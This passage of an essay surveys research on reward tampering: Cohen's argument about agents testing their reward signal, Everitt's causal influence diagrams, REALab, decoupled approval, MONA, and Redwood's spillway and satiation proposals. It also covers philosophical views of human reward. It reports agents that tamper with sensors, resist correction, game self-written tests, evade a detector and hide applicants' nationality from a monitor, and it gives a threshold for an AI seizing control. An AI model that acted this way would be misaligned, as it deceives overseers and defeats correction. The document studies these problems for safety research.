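which is more than 0.9 for any $q$ above zero. Cohen reaches a similar result for an agent that knows it will see no more rewards. It should maximise the average of its possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. With the magic box, that would mean guarding a piece of paper with a 1 on it and also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. Cohen remarks that this supports Russell's side of the exchange with Yudkowsky about agents that remain uncertain.

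The owners of this robot would usually get a clean floor and a useless camera. But even a small practical drawback to hanging the picture might deter the robot. At $q = 0.01$, the picture adds only 0.001 to the robot's expected score, so a one-in-500 chance that hammering in the nail would bring plaster down on the clean floor would be enough to stop the robot from hanging it.

### Telling the robot that a reading doesn't count

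Owners could try to teach the robot that fooling the camera doesn't count by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens and pressing a button that marks the reading as void. An interviewer suggested something like this to Cohen, who answered that the camera hypothesis could survive with an exception added, so that the target is a high reading whenever nobody is pressing the button.

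The correction may still help. Suppose the robot initially assigns 89% probability to the target being a clean floor, 10% to high readings, and 1% to high readings except when someone presses the button. The voided reading rules out the 10% hypothesis, and $q$ falls from 11% to 1/90, or about 1.1%. A robot that could test over 100 days with little lost work would still experiment, since its threshold is 0.2%, but one that had to give up a day's work would not. Cohen says he would like people to investigate whether a series of such corrections could make the camera hypothesis so complicated that an agent would ignore it.

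Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. The agent observes people's actions through a record entered into its machine, so it may suppose that people act in order to have human-like actions entered there. An agent that believed this would try to take control of the machine and make sure such actions kept being entered. Cohen thinks an agent might find this hypothesis less plausible from the start than the corresponding one about reward. People's actions can be evidence against many mistaken hypotheses about what they want, but some hypothesis that they want the record itself will fit whatever the agent observes.

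### How strongly can a prior favour the floor?

Cohen agrees that some agents would have a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a very simple hypothesis. The alternative requires a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and a memory cell that records the result. A program that plans rationally might never test such a complicated hypothesis.

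A common way to formalise a preference for simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit, or binary digit, that it takes to describe. If the camera hypothesis takes $k$ more bits than the floor hypothesis, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 2^{-k}$$

Ten extra bits make $q$ about one in a thousand, and the test that sacrifices little is worth making only if the robot expects to work for at least about 205 days. With 20 bits, it would need to expect about 570 years of work, and with 30 bits almost 600,000 years. Cohen similarly says that an agent that cares only about its next five rewards shouldn't test a hypothesis it thinks a billion times less likely than the alternative.

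But a robot working in people's homes already needs a model of the world that includes cameras. Once that model covers the lens, the floor and the wiring, "the reading" may take few extra bits to describe, perhaps even fewer than "a clean floor". Cohen expects most advanced agents to be in this position, partly because developers will build them on models that already contain a lot of information about the world. He also expects people to have little reason to confine a very capable agent to a toy world like a chessboard, since the agent could choose useful toy problems better than they could.

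Cohen adds that an agent that dismissed the camera hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable hypotheses too, and so be less capable. His interviewer gave the example of a game in which the star an agent must reach has always been on the right. Cohen replied that if the star moves to the left, a good agent should try whichever of "go to the star" and "go right" seems more plausible, and learn from the reward. An agent already certain that it should go right would fail.

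This shows that an agent benefits from being open-minded about tasks people might set it, but it doesn't follow that the agent must be open-minded about whether people want the signal. For example, a robot can be certain that its job is to clean floors and still consider every possible explanation of how its camera works.

### When experimenting could end the robot's work

Assumption 4 also fails if the agent would have to give up a lot to try tampering. Cohen's general reply is that the agent can choose whichever test requires it to give up the least. He doubts that human operators could rule out an extremely capable agent finding a test that requires little.

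The most serious cost may be getting caught. Suppose there is a probability $s$ that the owners notice the robot's test and scrap it, so that it earns nothing more. Leaving aside the 0.02, the robot would then test only if

$$(1-s)(0.9 + 0.1q) > 0.9, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{9s}{1-s}$$

The number of days doesn't affect the decision, because a longer working life also gives the robot more to lose. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the robot would test only if $q$ were above about 9%. With a 10% chance, it wouldn't test even if it were almost certain that the reading was the target, because honest cleaning already earns it 90% of the maximum.

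This fits Cohen's view that the argument applies to very capable agents, which could keep $s$ small. It also means that good behaviour in a closely watched robot is poor evidence that $q$ is low.

### Where the prior comes from

If $q$ is exactly zero, no reading can raise it, and no experiment is worth running. An agent therefore escapes Cohen and colleagues' argument if its hypotheses don't include the signal as a target. Everitt and Hutter try to design such an agent by allowing only utility functions that ignore the sensor.

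Designers who wanted to exclude the signal as a target would have to say what counts as part of it. If they ruled out the camera's reading, the robot might still consider the voltage in the wire behind the camera, the value in a memory cell, or the owner's satisfied expression on checking the camera. The designers also can't ban every hypothesis about readings, because a reading is sometimes part of the job, as when an engineer asks the robot to adjust a faulty camera until it reads "clean" in a clean room.

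Preventing the agent from manipulating what it learns doesn't remove the difficulty. Even in what Armstrong and colleagues call an uninfluenceable learning process, the designers must supply the probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$. Suppose these give weight $q$ to the function that rewards high readings, whatever the environment. Then after any history $h$,

$$P(R_{\text{reading}} \mid h) = \sum_\mu q\,P(\mu \mid h) = q$$

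The agent can't talk itself into wanting high readings, but neither can it learn that people don't want them.

A neural network's prior depends on the network's design and everything it has learned so far. Nobody writes the prior down, and developers can't find it out by rewarding the robot for clean floors and watching it clean, because in a single choice the robot would clean the room whether $q = 0$ or $q = 0.5$.

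## Which designs take away the motive to tamper?

If developers can't tell whether a robot treats its readings as its target, they can try to build one that would gain nothing by changing the readings. To check such a design, they have to trace every way the robot's actions could raise whatever it maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams.

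### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision. Squares stand for the agent's choices, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else that matters. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from an item to a square means the agent knows about that item when it makes that choice.

For the cleaning robot, two chains of arrows run from the action to the reward:

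$$\text{action} \to \text{floor} \to \text{reading} \to \text{reward}$$
$$\text{action} \to \text{lens} \to \text{reading} \to \text{reward}$$

The owners want the robot to earn its reward through the floor. The chain through the lens gives it a possible motive to tamper.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows, solid or dotted, from one of the agent's choices to its reward. If every chain from the thing to the reward passes through later choices the agent makes with the same goal, the agent's only reason to influence it is to learn more from it. For example, if the robot reads a hand-held sensor before deciding whether to clean again, it gains nothing from making the reading high, only from making it accurate.

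An arrow in the diagrams means that one thing can affect another, not that it does, so the diagrams can rule out a motive to tamper but can't establish one.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the agent's reward is

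$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The two numbers $\theta$ sit on tiles in the grid. They should be 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out swapped, so the agent initially earns reward for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. If the agent steps on one of the tiles, the number on that tile changes sign.

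The agent tampers with the reward function itself when it steps on a tile, and with the feedback that would have corrected the function when it walks around the user. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only the four squares to its upper right, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, which tampers with the reward function's inputs but not the function itself, like the cleaning robot's picture.

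A standard reinforcement-learning agent avoids the user, sets both numbers to 1, and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it earns 2 per step, but the result is worth 0 by the designers' standard. Under the correct numbers, it would earn 1 per step for the diamond alone.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy, which Hibbard illustrated with methamphetamine, is for the agent to score every future it imagines with its current reward function. At time $k$ it maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at that time. In the causal diagram, this removes the arrow from the later reward function to the reward.

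A longer chain remains, in which the later reward function affects the agent's later actions, those actions affect the state, and the present reward function scores that state. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the agent by how they treat this chain.

An agent that takes into account possible changes to its reward function wants its later self to keep the same goal, so it doesn't rewrite the function and also resists correction. In the grid, it gathers rocks and stays away from both the tiles and the user.

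The other version plans as if it would always follow its present reward function, even if that function changes. This removes the arrow from the later reward function to the later actions. The agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past them and gathers diamonds after the correction. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. And because it doesn't plan for corrections, even foreseeable ones, it can waste several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then have to push them out again once the user has corrected it.

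Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Developers may also get either version without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions the agent will take, may produce the version that resists correction. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will always choose the best action from then on, may produce the version that doesn't.

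### Learning a reward function that the agent can't influence

An agent can accept correction and still plan for it if its reward depends on what people want, $\Theta_*$, which was settled before the agent did anything. People's feedback then affects the reward only through the agent's later choices, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way. In the grid, if such an agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

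Wanting information can itself be a dangerous motive, since an agent might interrogate people by force. The designers also have to tell the agent how feedback relates to $\Theta_*$, because it never observes the true reward and so can't learn this from experience. If the designers get the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

Another design avoids having to specify that relationship. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. Nothing the agent actually does can change what would have happened under that policy, so the learning process is what Armstrong calls uninfluenceable. But the agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under that policy. For example, if a robot starts bleaching a wooden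 floor and its owner objects, the robot may ignore the objection because the owner would not have mentioned bleach if the robot had stood beside them all day.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having an agent learn its reward function in one of these ways but plan as if nobody would ever change the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

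### Rewards computed from beliefs

None of this stops the robot from hanging a picture in front of its camera, because it can leave its reward function alone and still feed it false images. Hibbard proposed computing the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what the camera shows. A robot that remembers hanging the picture still believes the floor is dirty. This design removes the direct arrow from the camera reading to the reward, so the reading affects the reward only through the robot's beliefs.

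The reward function now has to interpret those beliefs. Suppose the robot's model of the world writes 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1). If developers retrain the model and the new version writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the old reward function will reward the robot for believing the floor is dirty. As with changes to the reward function, an agent that plans for such changes has a reason to stop developers from retraining its model, while one that ignores them doesn't. The beliefs must also include whatever the task depends on. A model trained only to predict camera images won't necessarily learn to track things that never show up in them.

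In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history could also prevent input tampering, by rewarding only one exact sequence of moves. In the second version of the grid, that sequence would be one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. But designers who knew the sequence could program it directly.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a content recommender that maximises likes. Its choices can affect users' preferences, which in turn affect its reward, so it may have a reason to change them. Penalising it for any change in preferences would give it a reason to stop users from developing new interests. If it instead ignored any reward gained by changing preferences, it would have no reason to push them either way, but users could still drift into an echo chamber by accident.

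### Feedback made of movable blocks

Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, so they can't show whether a design resists tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulation in which the agent's feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent spoils the next reading if it moves one block, and every reading from then on if it moves the other.

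*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary reward with approval, a rating of an action that already accounts for its long-term consequences. An agent given such ratings can choose the highest-rated action at each step without planning ahead. One task used for the comparison has small apples worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door that is worth 10 and ends the episode.

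In decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Suppose the agent can clean, which deserves a rating of 1, or push a block, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next rating the agent reads.

| What the agent does | Reading if it asks about cleaning | Reading if it asks about pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 1 | 0 |
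| Pushes the block | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary agent gets a rating for the action it just took, so it gets 1 for cleaning and 5 for pushing, and it learns to push. With decoupled approval, cleaning is rated 1 point higher than pushing, whichever action the agent carries out. Uesato and colleagues prove that under this design, tampering doesn't change the average update as long as it adds the same amount to every rating.

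They counted an episode as tampering if a reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty when a detector suspects tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a channel it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

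Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. The agent with ordinary approval gathered apples as intended and tampered only when its route happened to bring it next to a block, which it then picked up and threw. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling made a larger difference, reducing tampering from 26% to 12%.

The detector had stopped 98% of episodes by an agent it wasn't training, but an agent that trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks a little at a time and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

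The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was far better than most people's approval would be. Uesato and colleagues also think their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. If a robot persuades its owner that covering lenses is good housekeeping, only the rating of covering lenses rises, and decoupling doesn't remove that advantage.

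### Agents that follow approval without courting it

Uesato and colleagues built on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent predicts how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

Unlike the approval-seeking robot, an approval-directed agent doesn't choose actions for the ratings they will bring. Even though hanging the picture would bring high readings tomorrow, an approval-directed robot leaves it where it is if the owner would rate the idea 0 today. For the same reason, it doesn't try to put the owner in a generous mood.

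The design also tends to fail mildly. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless, rather than working hard at a mistaken goal and hiding the mistake. But the agent does nothing whose merit the overseer can't see, so in chess it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing at 1, crossing a collapsing bridge at −100 and the detour at 0.5, crossing has an expected rating of $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, so the agent takes the detour.

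### MONA

Google DeepMind has tested a version of this idea on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

at each step $i$, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Rewards from later steps don't count. In a causal influence diagram, this removes every arrow from later states and rewards to what the agent maximises now, so training gives it no reason to set up a trick that pays off later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

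A grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera shows the difference. Pushing a box into the hole gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. This increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while a MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

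In the experiments with language models, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same feedback. In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial test cases, then wrote code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

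In the other, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, they praised the finances of a Welsh teacher who spent almost her whole income, but warned that an English teacher with identical figures had little left to spend. The monitor detected almost none of this, and the models scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality. MONA models scored about as well as the finances allowed, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect their decisions.

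The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each loan task and used the outcome as the approval, the model in training again hid the applicant's nationality in its summaries. They describe this setup as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the model in training no longer coordinates with its later self. But it could still write summaries that the frozen model would respond to. Approval must therefore depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

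MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected answers. And it gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise, like the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor.

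### Optimising against a grader

Turner objects to designs in which an agent searches for whatever a grader will rate highest, because every grader makes mistakes and the search will tend to find them. A plan that only sounds as if it will clean the floor is useful to an agent that wants a high rating for its plan, but not to one that wants a clean floor.

The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose an overseer rates plans from 0 to 10, the best honest plan gets a 9, and one plan in a thousand confuses the overseer into giving a 10. The chance that an agent finds at least one such plan among $n$ is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 1% for ten plans, 63% for a thousand and over 99% for five thousand. Such a plan may be harmless when the agent carries it out, but the procedure does not ensure that it is good.

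The essay *In defense of maximization* replies that overseers needn't judge alone. They could use other AI systems of similar ability to look for objections, or listen to two agents argue for rival proposals. Weaker systems could look for flaws in the rating process beforehand. Ward and colleagues point out that the agent's reward would still depend on the overseer's judgement of its behaviour, so the agent would still have a reason to deceive the overseer, and would now have a reason to deceive the helper too. The agent and the helper might also collude.

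Help is enough only if it makes confusing plans rare relative to the number of plans the agent considers. If helpers reduced the confusing plans to one in ten thousand, but a stronger agent considered ten thousand plans, its chance of finding a confusing one would be back at 63%. MONA has the advantage that each search covers a single step, which the overseer can keep small. Turner's alternative, an agent that wants the clean floor itself, avoids the problem altogether, but only if developers can train one.

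### Giving the agent what it wants

Developers who fail at that may end up with an agent that wants high scores. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that they should consider giving it those scores, as long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous. The essay compares the wish for reward to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can drive almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

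The robot that gave weight $w$ to its readings and $1-w$ to actual cleanliness hung the picture if $w$ was above 0.9. If its owners instead guarantee it a reading of 1 whatever it does, hanging the picture is worth $w$ and cleaning is worth $w + 0.9(1-w)$, so it cleans for any $w$ below 1.

But the robot may not clean very hard. If it counts the effort of cleaning as a loss of 0.05, it will clean only if $0.9(1-w)$ is more than 0.05, so $w$ must be below about 0.94. Redwood Research similarly expects that a satisfied AI might give up too early on difficult problems, and suggests that a little extra training could correct this.

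The essay also gives a condition for when such an AI would try to seize control. Suppose it values the guaranteed payment as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap reward it can imagine, and believes the developers will keep their promise with probability $b$. If it wants only cheap rewards, it should try to seize control only if it thinks its chance of success is above $0.99b$. This threshold is 89% if $b$ is 0.9 but only about 50% if $b$ is 0.5, so it depends heavily on the developers' credibility.

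A more serious worry is that the AI's other motives remain once it has its reward. If 90% of its motivation is a wish for scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the first leaves the second to drive its behavior. Redwood Research accepts that this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy the AI's wish for reward. Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences, and when it did choose a payment, it chose a donation to charity.

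*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, by Anders and Alex at Redwood, goes further and proposes creating the wish for scores deliberately. Flawed training will probably reward some cheating. If a model already has a mild wish to score well on the current task, training may strengthen that wish instead of a worse motive, as a dam's spillway carries off floodwater that would otherwise damage the dam. After deployment, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so its other motives would guide its behavior.

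A spillway changes what the model is like before the training begins, whereas in inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't come to associate cheating with wider misbehaviour. Anders and Alex warn that a spillway might make models cheat sooner and more often in training, or displace the good motives it relies on. It also wouldn't affect cheating that has become a reflex, since a reflex doesn't depend on wanting a score.

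*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* reports the first experiments, which used the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the model documents about an assistant with a spillway motivation, and then examples of that assistant's reasoning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test, so that correct code failed and only cheating earned full reward. When they told the model afterwards that its score was guaranteed, it cheated less on new problems. When they left out the examples of reasoning, it cheated as much as it had in training.

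One commenter suggested that the model might have learned to cheat only when the prompt contained the wording from training. Another proposed trying prompts that differed from the training prompt by just a few words, which would help test this. Only ten problems were held back for testing, so the result is better treated as a reason to run that comparison than as evidence that the model's wish for a score was satisfied.

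A limited reward can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to how much the agent can gain. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave small agents in a grid three "needs" that grow over time, and rewarded them for relieving these needs as well as for reaching a goal. The strength of the needs is the sum of their squares, and each starts at 0.5, so the total starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The agent loses reward as the needs grow and regains it by relieving them, so it can't earn more than 0.75 this way over an episode. Metoyer then added a button that resets all three needs.

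On every layout Metoyer checked, the best plan is to press the button once or twice and still go to the goal, which earns a total of at least 1.46. But on one task, 71 of 80 agents learned to reach the goal reliably without the button, and only 2 of 80 did with it. The rest of the agents with the button kept acting almost at random. These agents learned from scratch by trial and error and couldn't understand a promise, so they are a poor guide to what a language model would do. But they show that a design can make abandoning the task earn less than doing it and still produce agents that never learn to do it. Deducting 0.1 for each press solved the problem in every run, but with a deduction of 0.01 only 3 of 20 agents learned the task.

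## Do people treat their own rewards as evidence?

People have a kind of reward signal too. Food, warmth and praise set off activity in the brain that makes us more likely to repeat whatever led to them. Yet few people organise their lives around maximising that activity, and many would refuse Nozick's experience machine. If people use their rewards as evidence about something else, they are real examples of target-seeking agents.

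On the constitutive reading of reward, a person ultimately seeks the signal itself. This is the textbook view of artificial agents. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) examines a strong form of it, in which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a signal the agent receives. On the evidential reading, the signal is information about what is worth seeking, and it can be wrong.

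### Ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) defend the evidential reading in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They point out that someone who gets what they wanted and finds it dull will often say they only thought they wanted it. People talk this way about a mistaken belief, not about an urge that has faded. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people have beliefs about their own values and propose that rewards are the evidence for those beliefs.

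Suppose someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming and feels disgusted, so she lowers her estimate of how good they are. Next she hears that they are very healthy. This raises her estimate without any reward signal, because she already believes that health is valuable. Finally, she reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her, so her disgust isn't much evidence about what she values, and she raises her estimate part of the way back.

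The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose that before she felt disgusted, she thought there was a 20% chance that eating larvae really goes against her values, and, independently, a 50% chance that she has an innate aversion to eating insects. Either would be enough to disgust her. Once she feels disgusted, the first probability rises to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

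If she then becomes 90% sure of the innate aversion, it falls to 28%. If she becomes certain, it returns to 20%, because her disgust is then no more evidence than a 10 from a camera she knows is stuck.

In *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, a discussion of the proposal, a reader raises the case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but chooses not to. One of the proposal's authors replies that the sadist can explain away the pleasure just as the diner explains away her disgust. The reader answers that the pleasure in hurting and the wish to make people happy both look like values, though of different kinds. The objection is fair, because the diner's enjoyment of the first mouthful is presumably innate, like her disgust, and she counted it in favour of escamoles. She needs some further reason to treat the enjoyment as evidence of her values and the disgust as interference.

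### Values as a pattern in the rewards

Wentworth and Lorell offer such a reason in a second essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). They define a person's values as the consistent valuation that gives the shortest accurate description of the person's rewards. If half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is faulty, not that half the scene has become a blue rectangle. Similarly, if a person feels a rush after taking a drug, it is simpler to describe their rewards by saying that the drug interfered than by saying that their values suddenly changed.

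The definition also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Someone who has a child may have lastingly different rewards afterwards, which is a change in values. Someone who thought they wanted power whatever it took, and then feels squeamish about stepping on others to get it, may realise that they would always have felt this way, which changes only their beliefs about their values. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that all this depends on a fact about people, since someone would have no values in this sense if no consistent valuation made their rewards easier to predict.

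They see their account as a version of value reinforcement learning, which they say avoids wireheading. The simplest value reinforcement learning agent does wirehead, but a person who attributes a rush to a drug avoids that mistake by taking the condition of the sensor into account.

### Two jobs for one signal

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view by asking what the reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to in people. That counterpart must be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce, because it drives learning from the start, and it must be what the person is ultimately trying to get.

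Temporal-difference learning is the standard model of the first job. The agent estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and after each step it moves that estimate towards the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next state. The size of the surprise is

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimate for the state it has left and $V(s')$ the estimate for the state it has reached. If a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets cheese worth 1, $\delta$ is 1, and the mouse comes to treat the sound as promising. Activity in the brain's dopamine neurons appears to track $\delta$.

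On one view, nativism, reward is the innate signal that things like food, sex and injury set off. This view suits the first job. But de Font-Reaulx objects that if nativism were true, science and love would only be means to setting off such signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. People regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it.

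A nativist can partly answer the first objection. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada suggests that innate rewards can become attached to new objects. A child who enjoys watching the Detroit Lions with their dad and friends may grow into an adult who finds the team's success rewarding in itself. This explains how people come to care about more than food and sex, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't press the button.

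The main rival to nativism is the view that reward is the achievement of goals, including ones people acquire. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, note that animals, unlike video game players, are not given points. They get only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must work out the value of these themselves. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn "setpoints" for things like financial stability and moral worth, much as the body has setpoints for water and temperature, and that reward is a reduction in the distance from these setpoints. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its distance from its setpoints is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.16$. A unit of water reduces this to about 2.24, and a unit of food only to 3, so water is more rewarding.

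Molinaro and Collins (2023) found in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* that how people experience an outcome depends on what else they could have got, which fits the goal-based view. De Font-Reaulx objects that this view can't easily explain where new goals come from. If someone learns to care about proving a mathematical conjecture, that learning must itself have aimed at something, and on this view the aim has to come from a goal. Proving a conjecture also seems to play a very different role in the mind from tasting sugar.

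### Reward as a kind of perception

De Font-Reaulx's solution is that the innate signal drives learning, but the mind tries to get something else, a quantity called basic value that it can only estimate. Vision works in a similar way. The brain uses the signal that light produces in the retina to judge how far away an object is, which is a fact about the object and not the retina. Some philosophers already held that desires present things as good much as perception presents them as near or red, a view that McCormack (2023) calls perceptualism.

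On this account, a reward from a drug or a button is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. Reflection can also change what we want without any new reward. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. We also don't need an earlier goal to explain a new one, because the new goal is a new estimate of the same basic value.

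The formal version is a Markov decision process with a hidden parameter $\theta$, which fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$. The agent never sees the true parameter, $\theta^*$. It receives observations $o$, such as reward signals, whose probabilities depend on $\theta$, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to $\theta$ at time $t$, and $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the value of state $s$ if $\theta$ is the true parameter, it estimates the value of $s$ as

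$$\hat V(s) = \sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\,V^*_\theta(s)$$

This resembles the assistance games and corrupted reward channels that de Font-Reaulx cites, except that the hidden standard belongs to the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward signal is itself the basic value.

Brains may not do anything as elaborate as Bayesian updating. But temporal-difference learning still arrives at the right values if it treats the observation as its reward, keeps a separate estimate for each state, and gets a signal that is right on average:

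$$\mathbb{E}\left[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}\right] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Random errors then do no lasting harm. Suppose a bowl of lentils is worth 1 and a doughnut 0. If the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 2 for lentils, and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for doughnuts, the errors average out over many meals.

Systematic errors in a reward signal don't average out with experience. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. If the signal is always 0.2 for lentils and 0.9 for doughnuts, the learner learns those values and chooses doughnuts, however much it eats. A Bayesian learner that knew its signal measured sweetness could correct for this. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned people to interpret such signals in ways that steer them towards what is good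 for them. That may be broadly true, but the sugar example shows how this tuning could fail when the food supply changes.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because doing so would produce misleading evidence about its own target. That holds for an agent that knows how its signals arise. An agent that learns only by temporal differences would press the button whether reward is its target or evidence about its target, since it makes the same updates in both cases. People who read calorie counts have information that such an agent lacks.

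Sripada, speaking at the same symposium, argues that an agent can't correct bad aims by learning from reward in the way a Bayesian can correct poor beliefs by learning from evidence. In Sripada's view, a reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, not to the beliefs themselves, and learning can't change that standard. De Font-Reaulx agrees that the ultimate target never changes, but the two disagree about whether the signal is that target. Something similar to Sripada's point still applies to the hidden-parameter model, because the agent needs some initial view of how signals relate to $\theta$ and can't learn from rewards alone whether that view is right.

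### People who endorse the drug

Wentworth and Lorell's drug user doesn't treat the rush as evidence of what they value, but Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain, points out in the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that other users say they love the drug. He suggests that the difference depends on how people feel about the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. Those who find that thought unpleasant, perhaps for social reasons, will describe the craving as an intrusion, while those who find it pleasant will call it a desire. Similarly, someone whose allergy pill makes them drowsy may at first blame the pill, but later decide that they don't care about their work and want to go to bed.

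Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* claims that such feelings can come from a small reward people get when they imagine how they look to people they admire, which may happen thousands of times a day. Someone could then disown a craving because doing so earns that reward, without inferring anything about their true values. Byrnes gives no measurements to support the "thousands" figure, but his explanation doesn't depend on it.

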